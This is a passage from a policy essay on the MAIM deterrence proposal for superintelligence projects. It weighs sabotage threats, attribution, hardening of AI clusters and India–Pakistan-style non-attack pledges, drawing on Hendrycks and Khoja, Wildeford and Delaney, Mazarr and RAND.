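Stealing a rival's model weights may be an alternative to repeated attacks on its power equipment, and it would cause no physical damage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that such theft counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. However, it also gives a second state a dangerous model, which makes a loss of control more likely.

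### Would the threat restrain anyone?

According to Rehman and colleagues, a state may have little to gain by giving in to a threat of sabotage, because stopping its project means losing it, which is about the worst that sabotage could do.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10 and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. Continuing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing, so the state continues. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If failure also brings damage and sanctions that cost another 20, continuing is worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, and the state is better off stopping. MAIM therefore requires either very reliable sabotage or a punishment beyond the loss of the project.

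A harsher punishment is riskier for the state that threatens it. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation, and American leaders might assume that a Chinese threat was a bluff. Governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing data centers as outrageous, so a state that carried out its threat would look like the aggressor.

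Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because it could steer developers away from the most dangerous methods and make them spend money on protection. If a state kept going despite a series of warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

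This claim is more modest than the original. A threat that only slows a determined rival allows some time for negotiations, but it may not keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it understood the likely response. Whether a state would continue depends on how its leaders weigh a possible war against permanent defeat, and there is no comparable case to help predict their choice.

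The two sides also disagree about whether nuclear deterrence is the right comparison. Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, such as clear attribution and weapons that would survive a first strike, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on striking first rather than retaliating. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

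Mazarr objects that MAIM makes first strikes part of normal policy. In his account, the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain from striking first. The comparison with Iran doesn't resolve his objection, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten the United States, whereas the United States and China could destroy each other's cities. An approach that a strong state uses against a weaker one may be far more dangerous between equals.

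### Why a hidden attack is a poor warning

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. This is partly true, since an investor who expects a cluster to be wrecked has a reason not to build it, even without knowing who would wreck it.

But for a threat to deter, the rival also has to know what to stop doing, and sabotage disguised as an accident can't convey that. A developer that blamed its own engineers would buy better pumps and continue the research the attacker wanted to stop. Even if it suspected sabotage, it might not know whether the attacker objected to superintelligence in general, one particular experiment or the cluster's effect on local electricity prices.

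| Type of action | What the victim learns | Problem for the state behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that passes for an accident | Its equipment failed | The victim has no reason to change its plans |
| Obvious sabotage by an unknown attacker | Somebody wants to stop its work | The victim may blame the wrong state or misread the motive |
| Sabotage that a state admits privately | Who objects, and what would satisfy them | The victim knows whom to punish, and the admission may leak |
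| Open attack | Who objects, as the rest of the world also learns | The victim's government is under public pressure to retaliate |

Private admission looks like the best compromise. The victim's government gets the warning but can keep quiet if it wants to avoid a war. But any inside detail the attacker reveals to make its claim believable could help the victim find the insider or compromised supplier and cut off the attacker's access.

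A state could also threaten sabotage publicly and then carry it out secretly. The victim might guess why a suspicious failure happened, but the attacker could still deny causing it. However, the threat would make that state the obvious suspect after every transformer fire, including accidental ones. By the reasoning of Baliga and colleagues, the threat would also help others attack without being blamed. If China publicly threatened to sabotage American superintelligence projects, then Russia, North Korea or an extremist group could attack a cluster and expect Americans to blame China.

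The same reasoning counts against an alternative that Wildeford and Delaney discuss, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack under MAIM. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. This commitment could work well against an open missile strike. After an ambiguous failure, though, the United States would have to either punish a state that might be innocent or break its word.

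### Does hardening calm a rival or alarm it?

Hardening a cluster should help deter attacks by making them less rewarding. But under MAIM it can also look like preparation for a breakout, because a state that no longer fears sabotage can race ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state did so while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would take it as confirmation of hostile intent.

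The comment that defends MAIM goes further and says that states should work to keep AI projects vulnerable. That might mean keeping compute centralized even after it becomes practical to spread it out.

Researchers at RAND argued for the opposite approach in 2026. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whichever country first develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr recommends a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It involves hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from a first strike.

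Resilience has a clear advantage over deliberate vulnerability because it also protects against accidents, thieves and extremists. These dangers are common, so no company would leave a generator open to arson to reassure a foreign government.

Hardening could be stabilizing once it is complete but dangerous while it is under way, especially if it begins suddenly during a crisis. If a rival already considering sabotage believes that in 18 months a project will be too well protected to stop, it has a reason to act before then. Building protection into every new site from the start would attract much less attention.

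Spare transformers, fire walls and copied checkpoints shorten an outage without concealing anything, whereas moving a project into a secret bunker prevents rivals from seeing what it is doing, so they may assume the worst. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions, but a rival that can't find the clusters has only American promises to rely on. Hardening sites without hiding them therefore seems safer.

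### Pledges not to attack

Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, an arrangement he describes as a mirror image of MAIM. The United States could make the promise part of its official doctrine. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could build other measures on top of them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, describes the US-Chinese race as likely to intensify, which may make trust hard to build.

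India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear powers, set a precedent in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even in years of armed clashes. This shows that enemies can maintain such an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement prevents attacks, since both countries already had good reasons not to bomb a reactor.

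A pledge for AI would have to specify whether it covers the power supply. Mazarr doesn't discuss this, but a pledge that protected only the data halls would leave a saboteur free to damage the substation outside the fence. Covering every power station that might serve a cluster would be difficult, because armed forces regard parts of an enemy's grid as legitimate targets in war. The two governments might more easily agree on a pledge that applied only in peacetime and named the substations and plants that mainly serve large clusters.

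Deniable sabotage is the obvious way to cheat on a pledge. The pledge doesn't make sabotage easier to trace, but it can increase a state's losses if it is caught, because the state will also have broken its word. In the example at the start of this section, a state with a 24% chance of being punished attacked because punishment meant a loss of only 30. If breaking a pledge raised the total loss to 45, the expected loss would be 10.8, just above the gain of 10.

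Supporters of MAIM could object that a pledge gives up the means of enforcing limits on AI. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop violations. A leading state that no longer feared sabotage might develop AI faster. Governments could reduce this danger by protecting only clusters under agreed monitoring, so that a state would lose the protection if it hid a project or expelled the inspectors.

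The most useful part of a pledge might be a procedure for unexplained failures. When a large cluster went down, its government would contact the other side before accusing it, and the two could compare any evidence they were willing to share. The procedure wouldn't catch many saboteurs, because a guilty state would lie, but it could prevent some retaliation for accidents and would take little effort to try.
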